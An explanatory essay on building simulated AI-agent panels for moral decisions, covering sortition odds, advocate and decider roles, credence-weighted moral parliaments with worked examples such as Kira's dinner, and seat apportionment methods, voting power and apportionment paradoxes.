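For a randomly drawn panel to have at least a 95% chance of including a view held by a fraction *p* of people, the number of seats *n* must be at least log 0.05 / log(1 − *p*). For a view held by 5% of people, this is 58.4, so the panel needs 59 seats.

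| Share who hold the view | Missed with 6 seats | Missed with 12 seats | Missed with 100 seats | Seats for a 95% chance of inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 89% | 37% | 299 |
| 5% | 74% | 54% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 10% | 53% | 28% | under 0.01% | 29 |
| 20% | 26% | 7% | under 0.01% | 14 |

An assembly of 100 people drawn by lot will nearly always include someone who holds a view held by 5% of the population, even without a quota for it, but a simulated panel of six drawn the same way usually won't. If half the population is divided evenly among ten such views, a 12-seat draw will miss more than five of them on average.

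For human assemblies, *p* has to be the view's share among the volunteers. If a view held by 5% of the population is held by only 2.5% of volunteers, the chance that a 110-seat panel has no one who holds it rises from 0.4% to about 6%.

An unrestricted draw is therefore a poor way to fill a small panel when the designer already knows which views she wants on it. She should reserve seats for those views and randomize only the details she has no reason to control, such as a persona's age or job.

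### Separating advocates from deciders

The members of a citizens' assembly don't have to supply every argument themselves. Climate Assembly UK heard from 47 speakers, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, but only its 108 members decided what to recommend. Members of Parliament, local councillors and paid employees of political parties could not be members. When the broadcaster David Attenborough visited, he took questions about his life and work but not about his views on net zero.

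*Beyond the Echo Chamber* (Barrett, Gal and colleagues, 2025) describes how citizens' assemblies generally work. An expert witness gives evidence, and members discuss it in groups of about eight to ten. The organizers reshuffle the groups before the next expert speaks, and the members eventually vote on recommendations they have written.

A simulated debate could divide the work in the same way. Each advocate would represent a listed view and could speak and reply but not vote. Deciders would hear the advocates, ask questions and vote. The two groups could then follow different seat rules. For example, a health authority might give one advocate to each of the seven views on the triage list and choose 25 deciders whose starting positions match a survey of the district. A view held by 2% of residents would get a full hearing without getting a seventh of the votes. This suits an authority that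 wants both varied arguments and a vote that reflects its public, which is hard to achieve with a single panel.

Separating advocates from deciders also makes the votes more informative. When a persona is instructed to defend the Kantian position, its vote for the Kantian policy shows very little. A decider has no position to defend, so its vote is more likely to depend on what the advocates said.

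However, somebody still has to write the deciders' instructions. Deciders without personas will judge as the base model does by default, so 25 votes may amount to one opinion counted 25 times. Starting positions taken from a survey are safer than demographic personas, which missed public opinion in Jang's Korean study, but the survey doesn't show how much argument should change a decider's mind. The timing of surgery in Bai's simulated spine department depended heavily on the personas of the chair and deputy, so the deciders' instructions need at least as much scrutiny as the list of advocates.

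Choosing the advocates gives a designer influence too. Critics of real assemblies worry that organizers can steer the result through their choice of experts. Barrett and colleagues tested this with a mathematical model of how opinions change, fitted to survey data from the Citizens' Assembly of Scotland. They concluded that assemblies reach robust results regardless of which experts speak and in what order, even when the experts hold extreme views.

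That is less reassuring than it sounds. They judged the model by whether members move closer to the experts, keep some variety of opinion, converge, and abandon extreme views. A model can meet all four criteria with any set of experts and still recommend different policies for different sets, because members move toward whichever experts are chosen. The simulated members were also not language models. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's round-robin debates, GPT-4.1 tended to follow earlier speakers, which is a good reason to vary the order of the advocates between runs.

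### What carries over to simulated panels

Many sortition procedures address problems that don't arise with personas. Nobody needs a persona's consent, so the designer has no skewed pool of volunteers to correct. But self-selection can still affect the sources she builds personas from. Survey records, for example, describe only people who agreed to answer the survey.

Personas also have no claim to an equal chance of a seat. Flanigan and colleagues cite political theorists who value equal chances for the sake of equality of opportunity, but a persona loses no opportunity when it isn't drawn. The designer can therefore ignore LEXIMIN's main goal and concentrate on getting a good range of panels. Agents also don't fall ill or change their minds about coming. Real members do so often enough to have prompted new research. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting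 Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, study how to choose replacements, while *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) proposes choosing a panel that stays close to its quotas when some members leave.

The biggest practical difference is that a designer can draw a simulated panel fifty times and see how much the verdict depends on which views are drawn. A second citizens' assembly would cost about as much as the first, and its organizers would have to explain why they weren't satisfied with the first answer.

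Repeating the draw also makes small views more likely to appear. Ten separate draws of six seats fill 60 seats, which gives a 5% view about a 95% chance of appearing at least once. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) considers assemblies in which one panel follows another, and distinguishes between representation in each panel, in all the panels so far, and in the whole series. Six seats are too few to represent every view in each panel, but the designer can aim for representation across the whole series. She could schedule the 5% view for three of the 60 seats instead of leaving its inclusion to chance.

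She could keep drawing until she likes the verdict. A lottery is valuable partly because it prevents organizers from choosing members for bad reasons, and unlimited redraws remove that benefit. She should fix the number of draws in advance and report every result.

Selection by lot cannot give a simulated panel a public mandate. Even among human assemblies, some only advise while others have the power to decide, as *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* explains. When an assembly does persuade the public, it helps that its members are ordinary people who gave up their weekends and that anyone might have been invited. No resident could have been chosen for a simulation, so drawing its personas by lot doesn't earn the same trust.

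### Building a representative panel through prompts

*The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations* (Rountree and Gastil, 2026) proposes using prompts, without a lottery, to make a simulation meet the standards that scholars apply to human deliberation, including representative participants. It demonstrates the method with GPT-4o. The user first asks for ten personas, each with a different position relevant to the issue. The user then asks whether any important perspectives or stakeholder groups are missing, and tells the model to rewrite the ten personas to include them, adding that one persona may have several relevant identities. Later prompts split the ten into groups, which discuss the values at stake, then suggest, weigh and rank policies.

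Asking about missing groups takes almost no effort, and any designer who lets a model propose the roster should do it. But the same model draws up the list and checks it, so it could miss a group that rarely appears in its training data both times. Rountree and Gastil suggest interviewing a range of people and reading public debate on the issue to look for major gaps. This would be a much stronger check, though they leave this testing to future research.

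Another problem with keeping the number at ten is that new perspectives can enter only by replacing old ones or by sharing a persona. In the paper's example debate about mental health in schools, one participant is both a teacher and a parent with privacy concerns, and another is both a state legislator and a former student. Real people combine roles like this, but combined roles make a persona's rankings harder to interpret.

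The prompts also call for variety, which is different from representativeness. In a panel of ten different positions, each gets a roughly equal share of the seats, however many people hold it. The prompts include no population figures, although the paper mentions methods that condition a model on the characteristics of a target population. A user who wants a representative panel still needs survey figures, and should have an ordinary program make the draw.

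The method also combines the roles of advocate and decider. A principal and a legislator are full participants in the schools debate, whereas Climate Assembly UK would have barred the legislator from membership. The sample prompts generate all the speeches and then the rankings in one conversation with the model, and instruct it to match each ranking to the persona's values. The rankings are therefore closer to the model's summary of what each persona ought to prefer than to ten separate votes.

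Rountree and Gastil warn of the dangers of simulation, using the political theorist Iris Marion Young's distinction between external exclusion, where a group is absent, and internal exclusion, where it is present but others discount what it says. Adding a persona fixes only external exclusion. They ask anyone running a simulation to disclose the software, training data and prompts, how many times the simulation has run, and how the results will affect the decision.

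They are less consistent about what a simulation may replace. They argue that it should complement human deliberation, and that using it as a full substitute would be an "anti-democratic shortcut". Yet they also suggest that local governments short of money might use simulations in place of advisory assemblies. Such a government would do better to follow one of their examples, in which a health official facing a new virus produces a simulated debate in minutes, then spends the first 72 hours showing it to the communities concerned and asking for their comments.

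## Seats in proportion to credence

*Credence weighting* gives each moral theory seats according to how likely someone thinks it is to be correct, rather than giving every theory equal seats or counting how many people hold it. A theory in which that person has credence *c* gets *c* × *n* of a panel's *n* seats, so 40% credence in utilitarianism would give it four seats out of ten. The rule suits a hospital chair who has to make the triage decision herself and can't settle on a moral theory. It comes from the moral parliament, a model that philosophers devised for imaginary delegates.

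### Deciding without knowing which theory is right

People often have to act without knowing the facts. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give the example of Alice, who packs waterproofs for a day that turns out dry. Packing them was still sensible if rain was likely enough. *Moral uncertainty* is uncertainty about what matters morally, and it can remain even when all the facts are known. Someone may know exactly how farmers raise pigs and still not know whether eating pork is wrong. Most people who think about ethics are probably in this position. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) repeats Bogosian's argument that when opinion is widely divided among moral theories, a judgment based on any single one is unlikely to be right.

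Some philosophers think a person should do what the true moral theory requires, whatever her credences and whether or not she can tell which theory that is. This view gives little help to a chair who has to decide before she knows which theory is true.

My Favorite Theory and My Favorite Option are two rules for acting on one's credences, but the most popular rule among philosophers is to maximize *expected choice-worthiness*. Each theory scores every option on how worthy of choice it is. The person multiplies each score by her credence in that theory, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. The rule takes account of how much is at stake, but it needs a common scale for all the theories. Philosophers have no widely accepted way to compare the wrongness of eating pork on a theory that forbids it absolutely with its wrongness on a theory that weighs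 gains and losses in welfare.

The rule can also lead someone to live almost entirely by a theory she barely believes, a problem known as *fanaticism*. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Heiyau is almost sure that insects feel nothing. But about 10¹⁹ of them are alive at any time, so her tiny doubt leads her to devote nearly all her time and money to reducing their suffering.

### The moral parliament

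In *Moral uncertainty*, a blog post about his work with Toby Ord, Bostrom (2009) offered a parliament as a metaphor that seemed roughly right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, the delegates bargain and vote, and the person acts on the result. Suppose someone gives 90% credence to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total happiness. The egoist delegates would win most votes, but the utilitarians could trade their influence on most issues for influence on the few they care about most. The person might then donate part of her income to research on threats to humanity's survival and otherwise live selfishly.

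Newberry and Ord worked out a procedure in 2021. The simplest version has 100 delegates, one for each percentage point of credence. Before a vote, delegates may trade support on one motion for support on another, propose new options or agree to back a compromise. Each delegate then votes for one option.

If the option with the most votes wins, the delegates of a theory with 51% credence never need to bargain. Newberry and Ord therefore favor *proportional chances voting*, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. For example, suppose one theory has 70 delegates and another has 30, and the two theories score three options as follows.

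| Option | Score for the 70 | Score for the 30 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 8 | 8 |

If the delegates don't reach a deal, A has a 70% chance of winning and B has a 30% chance. The larger group can expect 7 points and the smaller group 3. Both groups do better with C, so all 100 delegates have a reason to vote for it. Under ordinary majority rule, the larger group would have chosen A.

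A real lottery would sometimes select an option that hardly anyone supports. Newberry and Ord avoid this by having the delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery will decide, while the option with the most votes wins. Bostrom's post had already described this "extra trick". Expecting a lottery gives the delegates a reason to compromise.

A philosopher can stipulate what imaginary delegates believe, but the designer of a simulated debate would have to tell the agents, falsely, that a lottery will decide the outcome. The agents may not act on this, since descriptions of the trick are online and could be in a model's training data. A hospital board may also dislike a procedure that relies on deception. Running a real lottery would be honest, but it would occasionally pick a bad option.

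### Kira's Dinner

Newberry and Ord test their proposal on Kira's choice of dinner. They call her three kinds of utilitarianism Human Welfare, Vertebrate Welfare (which counts pigs but not clams) and Animal Welfare, and they call the ban on pork No Pork.

| View | Credence | Pork pie | Linguine | Lentil curry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 40% | Permissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
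| Vertebrate Welfare | 30% | Impermissible | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Animal Welfare | 10% | Impermissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
| No Pork | 20% | Impermissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Total credence that the dish is permissible | | 40% | 50% | 30% |

My Favorite Theory follows Human Welfare and picks the pie, while My Favorite Option picks the linguine. Neither rule accounts for the stakes. If Human Welfare is right, Kira loses only a little enjoyment from a wrong choice, but if one of the other views is right, a wrong choice may lead to an animal's slaughter or violate a prohibition.

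The example has no scores, so the next table uses invented ones to calculate expected choice-worthiness. For each view, it lists how many points each dish loses compared with that view's top-ranked dish.

| View | Pork pie | Linguine | Lentil curry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare (40%) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Animal Welfare (10%) | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| No Pork (20%) | 50 | 0 | 0 |
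| Expected loss | 18.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

The curry has the smallest expected loss, which agrees with Newberry and Ord's guess about this rule, but the margin is thin. If the loss from eating clams under Animal Welfare were 5 points instead of 10, the linguine would have the smallest expected loss, at 0.9.

In the parliament, the four views have 40, 30, 10 and 20 delegates, shares that a panel of six would have to round. Sixty delegates strongly object to the pie and ten to the linguine, but nobody strongly objects to the curry. Newberry and Ord expect the Animal Welfare delegates to bargain against the linguine, and everyone outside Human Welfare to bargain against the pie. They think the parliament would most plausibly settle on the curry, but admit that the example has too little detail for a formal verdict.

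That judgment relies heavily on the bargaining. If all the delegates vote for a dish their view permits, the curry can get at most 30 votes, from Animal Welfare and No Pork, and the pie gets 40. The curry can win only if other delegates vote for something their own view ranks lower. The Human Welfare delegates could get nothing in return for this on this ballot, because the curry is the dish they like least.

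The Human Welfare delegates could get something in return in another vote. Suppose Kira is also choosing a holiday, which matters a great deal to her welfare and very little to the other views. The other 60 delegates could promise to support the holiday that the Human Welfare delegates prefer in exchange for their votes for the curry. Or someone could propose a vegetable pie, which the Human Welfare delegates might like nearly as much as the pork. The verdict for the curry is plausible if the delegates can make deals across several decisions, but not if dinner is the only thing they vote on.

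The delegates' false belief in a lottery can also backfire here. If the No Pork delegates all vote for the curry, the pie wins by 40 votes to 30 and 30, although 60 delegates consider it impermissible. If those 60 had known that the option with the most votes would win, they could have united behind the linguine.

### Whose credences count

Bostrom, like Newberry and Ord, describes one person consulting her own credences. With a simulated panel, the credences could come from somebody else. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, suggests steering AI systems with an automated parliament whose mix of delegates depends on how likely "we" think each theory is, for example 40% for utilitarianism and 30% each for Kantianism and virtue ethics. The mix therefore depends on who "we" are. Hendrycks warns that such a parliament wouldn't guarantee that the AI is beneficial.

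The designer's own credences are the easiest to get, since she only has to type them in. They are also the easiest to abuse, because if she dislikes the first verdict, she can move a few points from one theory to another and run the debate again. She should write down the credences and her reasons for them before the first run.

If the panel is meant to help a client decide, the client's credences are the natural choice, though they are harder to elicit. Someone's willingness to bet on rain shows how likely she thinks it is, but nobody can settle a bet on Kantianism. An interviewer can instead ask whether the client is more confident that some form of consequentialism is correct or that a ball drawn from an urn with 40 red balls in 100 will be red. The interviewer then varies the number of red balls until the client finds it hard to choose. The client should also reserve some credence for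 theories that aren't on the list.

Members of a board have an incentive to exaggerate their credences. If the designer averages the credences of five members, one who is 60% sure of utilitarianism can report 100% and raise the average by eight percentage points.

The result of an expert survey depends on which experts the designer surveys, so it is less neutral than it seems. The 2019 EA Survey asked people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, which moral view they identified with most. About 67% chose utilitarianism, another 12% chose some other form of consequentialism, and only 3.5% chose deontology. The philosophers in the PhilPapers survey endorsed consequentialism and deontology about equally often.

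Neither survey measured credence. A respondent who ticks "utilitarianism" may be certain of it or may lean toward it only slightly. It would be better to ask every expert for a credence in each theory and average the answers. Even then, the designer needs a reason to treat the average as evidence about which theory is true. Without one, she is applying the population share rule to a very small population. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) openly takes this approach, using credences mainly to represent the share of people who favor each theory. The democratic rationale for population share would apply to its panel, and so would the objection that popularity doesn't make a theory true.

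A designer could also ask the language model for credences. One option in *MET*'s prompts has the model assign relative credibility to rival theories and choose the most probable answer. This takes little effort, but the model's answer may depend on its training and on the wording of the question. It may also depend on whether the model answers alone, since *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that identical agents made more utilitarian judgments after discussing a case together.

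The same model would usually write the speeches too, so any leaning could affect the debate twice. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) measured four models' opinions on moral dilemmas and other contentious questions before having them argue. The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. A model that leans utilitarian might therefore give utilitarians more seats and also argue more persuasively for them. The chair, who is accountable for the decision, has no obvious reason to use the model's credences instead of her own.

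### Majorities, stakes and the agenda

The delegates' belief in a lottery protects a minority only when there is something to trade. If 51 delegates want A, 49 want B and there is no third option, A wins, even if the 51 care very little and the 49 regard A as an atrocity.

Newberry and Ord reply that delegates can bring several decisions to the parliament at once and use their bargaining power on the ones that matter most to them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use an example to show how much this can help. Jenny has 50% credence in total utilitarianism and 50% in commonsense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give a million dollars either to homeless people or to efforts to prevent human extinction. In each pair of numbers below, the utilitarian score comes first.

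| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

The utilitarian theory puts much more weight on the donation, and commonsense morality puts much more on the killing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a formal bargaining rule instead of a vote. The rule starts from a *disagreement point*, the theories' scores if they reach no deal, and measures each theory's gain above that point. It then raises each gain to the power of the credence in that theory, multiplies the results, and picks the option with the largest product.

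If Jenny handles the two choices separately, she tosses a coin for each under the rule, which gives both theories an average score of 0. If she handles them together, with a disagreement point of −10 for both theories, she lets two die and prevents extinction. This follows each theory on the choice that matters more under that theory. Each theory gains 19, so the product is √19 × √19 = 19, compared with 10 for the coin tosses.

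*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) reports a similar effect in a simulation without language models. In a single trolley problem, the choice made by a method called Nash voting did not depend on how many people were on the track, but the number had some effect when the simulated agent faced two trolley problems in a row.

The chair could put several questions about the triage software on one agenda: whether to adopt it, whether nurses may overrule it and whether to tell patients about it. The Kantian delegates might accept the software if the other delegates agree to tell patients about it. Zohny's agents couldn't have made such a deal, because they voted once on four fixed policies.

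This gives whoever writes the agenda considerable power. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that the bargaining verdict depends on how broadly one describes the decision, and that no description short of a whole life's choices is privileged. Partly for this reason, they tentatively prefer a version of expected choice-worthiness. Newberry and Ord would use common sense and convene the parliament for decisions with serious moral stakes and fairly clear options. This advice is workable, but a designer who follows it should explain why she grouped the questions as she did. The disagreement point also matters, because if the hospital keeps its present queue when the delegates fail to agree, those who are content with the queue can hold out for better terms.

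### Choices that go in circles

The parliament's votes can also go in a circle, as Ursula did with her three theories. Suppose three theories each have a third of the delegates. From best to worst, the first ranks the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two-thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. An organizer who wants A to win can hold the vote between B and C first, so that B eliminates C and then loses to A.

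Putting all three options on one ballot prevents this trick. Separate ballots on different days can still contradict each other, and a single ballot on every choice in a person's life would be impossible to run. Newberry and Ord accept intransitivity as close to unavoidable. They cite Nick Beckstead's argument that, under uncertainty about facts, any approach is either too reckless about tiny chances of enormous stakes, too timid about them, or intransitive.

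### When nobody can state a precise credence

The chair may only be able to say that her credence in virtue ethics is somewhere between 10% and 25%. Sometimes this won't matter, but small differences can change a verdict. If Kira moved five percentage points of credence from Vertebrate Welfare to Human Welfare, the pie and the linguine would tie at 45% under My Favorite Option.

A designer can work with ranges instead of single figures. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) does this for the management of clinics. Agents representing stakeholders weight several criteria before and after deliberating, and the researchers turn the spread of answers into a range for each weight. They guard against every combination of weights within those ranges, including ones no agent proposed. The weights are for practical criteria,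 but the method would also work for credences. If the verdict is the same throughout the chair's range for a credence, she doesn't need a more precise figure, but if it changes, she knows that credence deserves more thought.

Szabo and Modgil argue that credences should also vary with the circumstances. In their example, a small firefighting robot can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of insulin in a country under blockade. Saving the insulin is better on utilitarian grounds if the blockade lasts, but the robot has too little time and computing power to predict that reliably. They would therefore reduce the credence in utilitarianism when evaluating the choice to save the insulin. They show that adjusting credences option by option can favor one action over another that every theory ranks higher.

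They don't regard this as a fatal flaw. But the doubt about the blockade is about facts, and a utilitarian delegate can allow for it by counting a smaller expected benefit. In a simulated debate, it seems safer to put such doubts in the case description and leave the credences unchanged.

### A parliament that calculates

Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* (2024) describes the research organization's web tool for dividing a charitable budget. Each "worldview" in the tool has scores from 0 to 1 for how much it values different kinds of beneficiary, present and future people, creating good or preventing harm, and goods such as pleasure or justice, along with an attitude to risk. The Kantian worldview, for instance, gives humans full weight and animals none. The tool's 19 hypothetical projects have matching scores, and it combines the two sets to calculate how strongly each worldview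 supports each project. Users express their credences by giving each worldview a number of delegates, such as ten each for two worldviews they consider equally likely. The delegates never debate. They are numbers in a calculation that combines the results under a rule the user chooses.

Rethink Priorities used the 2019 EA Survey to fill a parliament in which about two-thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of various kinds. The parliament chose among nine projects on global health, animal welfare and global catastrophes.

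| Rule | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| My Favorite Theory | Projects to prevent global catastrophes |
| Expected choice-worthiness | AI risk and shrimp welfare |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Several kinds of project |
| Nash bargaining | The widest spread of projects |

The delegates were identical every time, so people who agree on credences still face a large choice about how to combine them. The results also depended on factual estimates. Multiplying the assumed benefits of one catastrophe project by ten made it a favorite under expected choice-worthiness and Nash bargaining, but not under approval voting. Rethink Priorities also doubts that the scoring suits deontologists, who may care about which acts are permissible rather than how much value each project produces.

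Its 2025 example, *Navigating bioethical disagreements*, applies the tool to public health. Six worldviews, including a libertarian one and one that prioritizes people in the most immediate danger, divide money among hypothetical projects. In the infectious disease case, the six had equal representation rather than seats weighted by credence. Maximizing expected choice-worthiness gave a slight majority of the money to vaccine projects. A rule that does the best it can for the least satisfied worldview moved money toward antiviral drugs. Adding utilitarians increased the share for vaccines, though by less than one might expect. The developers assumed that all the projects would do about the same amount of good if fully valued. This isolates the moral disagreement, but a real health authority would have to estimate those benefits first.

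### A parliament of AI delegates

In *Automated Parliaments*, Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023) proposed a four-step process closer to a simulated debate. Each theory has one delegate, made up of three models that write, edit and score answers.

1. Each delegate writes an answer from the standpoint of its theory.
2. The other delegates edit that answer in turn. Each tries to bring it closer to its own theory while keeping it acceptable to the rest.
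3. Every delegate scores every finished answer from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the delegate's theory.
4. A program multiplies each score by the credence in that theory and adds the results. The answer with the highest total wins.

In one example, castaways have little food. The utilitarian proposes giving people food according to the value they can bring to the group. The virtue ethicist amends the proposal so that people get what they need to be productive and should donate any extra. The deontologist makes the donation a moral obligation.

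Credence affects the scores here rather than the number of delegates, so every theory has the same opportunity to edit. The last step in effect calculates expected choice-worthiness on a common scale from 0 to 1. The researchers worry that delegates might abandon their theories to please the others. For example, a deontologist could recommend that one person die to save five because that answer scores well overall.

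They tested only the scoring. Three chatbots saw 40 sample answers that people had scored for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, and then scored 20 more. Their total squared error was between 2.98 and 3.78. When the chatbots saw no samples and gave one score for all three theories, the error was between 4.60 and 12.23. The researchers report an average improvement of 57.3%.

The comparison is biased against single scores. One test answer was that lying is wrong even when it hurts nobody, and the human scores for it were 1 for deontology, 0.1 for utilitarianism and 0.8 for virtue ethics. Even the best possible single score, 0.63, would have an error of 0.45 on that answer. The test gives some evidence that chatbots can learn to score answers by theory, but no evidence that the editing produces good compromises.

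A non-exhaustive search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment in which language-model delegates had seats in proportion to credences and bargained before voting. Zohny's panels had equal seats and no bargaining. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt for "virtual bargaining", in which a single model lists the people involved and the possible actions, then simulates every side of a negotiation that aims to benefit everyone. The prompt does not include moral theories or credences.

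It is therefore unclear whether such delegates would insist on what matters most under their theory and concede the rest. Sachdeva and van Nuenen found conformity in round-robin debates, which suggests that some delegates might give in too easily. For deals across several votes, the program would also have to paste promises, such as the one about Kira's holiday, into the next debate, and the delegates might still break them.

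## From shares to whole seats

Population shares and credences rarely work out to whole numbers of agents. Converting them into whole seats is called *apportionment*, and it has a long history because legislatures have to do it too. The choice of rounding method usually moves a seat or two in a parliament, but on a panel of six it can decide whether a view is present at all.

If Kira's four views share a panel of six, Human Welfare's 40% comes to 2.4 seats, Vertebrate Welfare's 30% to 1.8, Animal Welfare's 10% to 0.6 and No Pork's 20% to 1.2. Rounding each to the nearest whole number happens to give six here, but this method often gives the wrong total. In an example from *Fairness in Apportionment* (Young 2004), three states have exact shares of 14.24, 2.41 and 4.35 seats, and ordinary rounding fills only 20 of the 21.

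### Three rounding methods

Alexander Hamilton proposed the *largest-remainder method* for the US House of Representatives. Each view first gets the whole-number part of its exact share, which here gives 2, 1, 0 and 1. The two remaining seats go to the views with the largest fractions, Vertebrate Welfare (0.8) and Animal Welfare (0.6), so the panel is 2, 2, 1 and 1.

*Webster's method*, known in Europe as Sainte-Laguë, divides each view's share by the same number, called the divisor, and rounds the result to the nearest whole number of seats. If that fills too many seats, the designer raises the divisor, and if it fills too few, she lowers it. With six seats, the natural starting divisor is 100/6, or about 16.7 percentage points of credence. Here it fills exactly six seats without adjustment, again giving 2, 2, 1, 1.

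The *D'Hondt method*, which Americans call Jefferson's, also sets a number of points per seat but drops every fraction of a seat. At 16.7 points per seat it fills only four seats, so the number has to be lowered. At 13 points it fills six.

| View | Credence | Exact share | Largest remainder | Webster | Credence ÷ 13 | D'Hondt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 40% | 2.4 | 2 | 2 | 3.08 | 3 |
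| Vertebrate Welfare | 30% | 1.8 | 2 | 2 | 2.31 | 2 |
| Animal Welfare | 10% | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.77 | 0 |
| No Pork | 20% | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 1.54 | 1 |

D'Hondt gives no seat to Animal Welfare, the only view that strongly objects to the linguine with clams, so the debate loses the argument about clams. On the other panel, Animal Welfare's single vote could not have stopped the linguine, because Human Welfare and Vertebrate Welfare have four votes between them and both prefer linguine to curry.

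In the pork pie case, by contrast, the rounding changes the result. Suppose the panel votes on whether to rule the pie out. The three views in favor of ruling it out together have 60% of Kira's credence. They win by four votes to two on the 2, 2, 1, 1 panel, but tie at three each on the D'Hondt panel.

D'Hondt favors large claimants because they lose a smaller percentage of their entitlement when a fraction is dropped. As Young points out, a state that goes from 40.5 seats to 40 loses 1.2% of its entitlement, while one that goes from 1.5 to 1 loses 33%. Over the five US apportionments from 1791 to 1830, exact shares would have given New York 123.6 seats and Delaware 8.5. Jefferson's method gave them 128 and 6. This bias makes D'Hondt a poor fit for a panel meant to include views with small shares, although guaranteeing each view a seat would correct the worst of it.

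An advantage of D'Hondt's method is that a view can't gain seats by being split. Suppose the designer lists three versions of Human Welfare with 13⅓% each. Under the largest-remainder method, each version has an exact share of 0.8 and gets a seat, so Human Welfare goes from two seats to three and Animal Welfare loses its only one. Webster's method also gives each version a seat. D'Hondt's method gives Human Welfare three seats either way. Under the other two methods, splitting a theory can gain it seats even with credence weighting, which divides its credence among the versions, because small shares may round up. A designer using either of those methods should decide which versions belong together before rounding.

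### Seats are not voting power

A view with half the seats may have much more than half the influence over a vote. The *Banzhaf index* measures this influence for a yes-or-no vote in which each view's agents vote as a block. A view is decisive in a winning combination of views if the combination would lose without it. A view's index is the number of winning combinations in which it is decisive, divided by the sum of these numbers for all views.

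On the D'Hondt panel, Human Welfare has three votes, Vertebrate Welfare has two, and No Pork has one. Winning takes four votes, and three combinations of these views have enough.

- Human Welfare and Vertebrate Welfare have five votes, and both are decisive.
- Human Welfare and No Pork have four votes, and both are decisive.
- All three have six votes, and only Human Welfare is decisive, because either of the others can leave without changing the result.

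Human Welfare is decisive three times and the others once each, so their shares of power are 60%, 20% and 20%. Vertebrate Welfare has two seats but no more power than No Pork has with one. Nothing can pass without Human Welfare, since the other two views have only three votes together.

The 2, 2, 1, 1 panel has six winning combinations. Each two-seat view is decisive in four of them and each one-seat view in two, so the two-seat views have 33% of the power each and the one-seat views 17% each. These match their shares of the seats, but only by coincidence. Adding a seventh seat under Webster's method gives 3, 2, 1, 1, and four votes are still enough to win. Human Welfare then has 50% of the power and each of the others has 17%, so Vertebrate Welfare loses half its power even though it keeps both its seats.

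The index counts every combination of views as equally likely, which is rarely true of moral views. Vertebrate Welfare and No Pork both object to the pie, so neither is likely to join Human Welfare in voting for it. Human Welfare's 60% therefore lets it block a ban on the pie but doesn't help it get the pie chosen. The index also assumes a yes-or-no vote, so it doesn't apply directly to a ballot with three dishes.

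A view with little voting power can still gain influence through bargaining or argument. Agents with the same persona might split their votes, which would break the assumption that they vote as a block. Under proportional chances voting with a real lottery, every vote adds the same amount to an option's chance of winning, so power is proportional to seats. The index is best used as a quick check before a debate, to find views whose votes could never change the outcome.

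### When an extra seat costs a view its place

The largest-remainder method has a fault, now called the *Alabama paradox*, in which adding a seat to the total can make someone lose a seat. In 1880 C. W. Seaton, chief clerk of the US Census Office, calculated seats for different sizes of the House and found that Alabama would get eight seats in a House of 299 but only seven in a House of 300.

Kira's credences don't produce it, but similar ones do. Here are four views on panels of six and seven.

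| Share | Exact share of six | Seats | Exact share of seven | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.40 | 2 | 2.80 | 3 |
| 38% | 2.28 | 2 | 2.66 | 3 |
| 13% | 0.78 | 1 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 9% | 0.54 | 1 | 0.63 | 0 |

The extra seat adds 0.40 to the largest view's exact share but only 0.09 to the smallest view's, so the two large views move ahead of the smallest in the order for leftover seats. A designer who enlarged this panel to make it more inclusive would take away the smallest view's only seat. Webster's method gives 2, 2, 1, 1 before the seat is added and 3, 2, 1, 1 after. As Young explains, methods that use a common price can't produce the paradox, because adding a seat only lowers the price, and no view can lose a seat when the price falls.

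A related fault, a version of the *population paradox*, appears when the shares change. Suppose a health authority repeats its survey and keeps its ten seats, and the three views' shares go from 49%, 46% and 5% to 51.5%, 44% and 4.5%. The smallest view has lost a tenth of its support and the middle one less than a twentieth. Yet the largest-remainder method changes the seats from 5, 5, 0 to 5, 4, 1, moving a seat from the middle view to the smallest.

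The mathematicians Michel Balinski and Peyton Young investigated whether any method avoids all such faults. One natural requirement is the *quota rule*, under which each view gets its exact share rounded up or down. The largest-remainder method always satisfies this rule, but D'Hondt can violate it. In a 20-seat example from *A Mathematical Analysis of an Election System Proposed by Gottlob Frege*, D'Hondt gives 18 seats to the largest claimant, whose exact share is 16.1.

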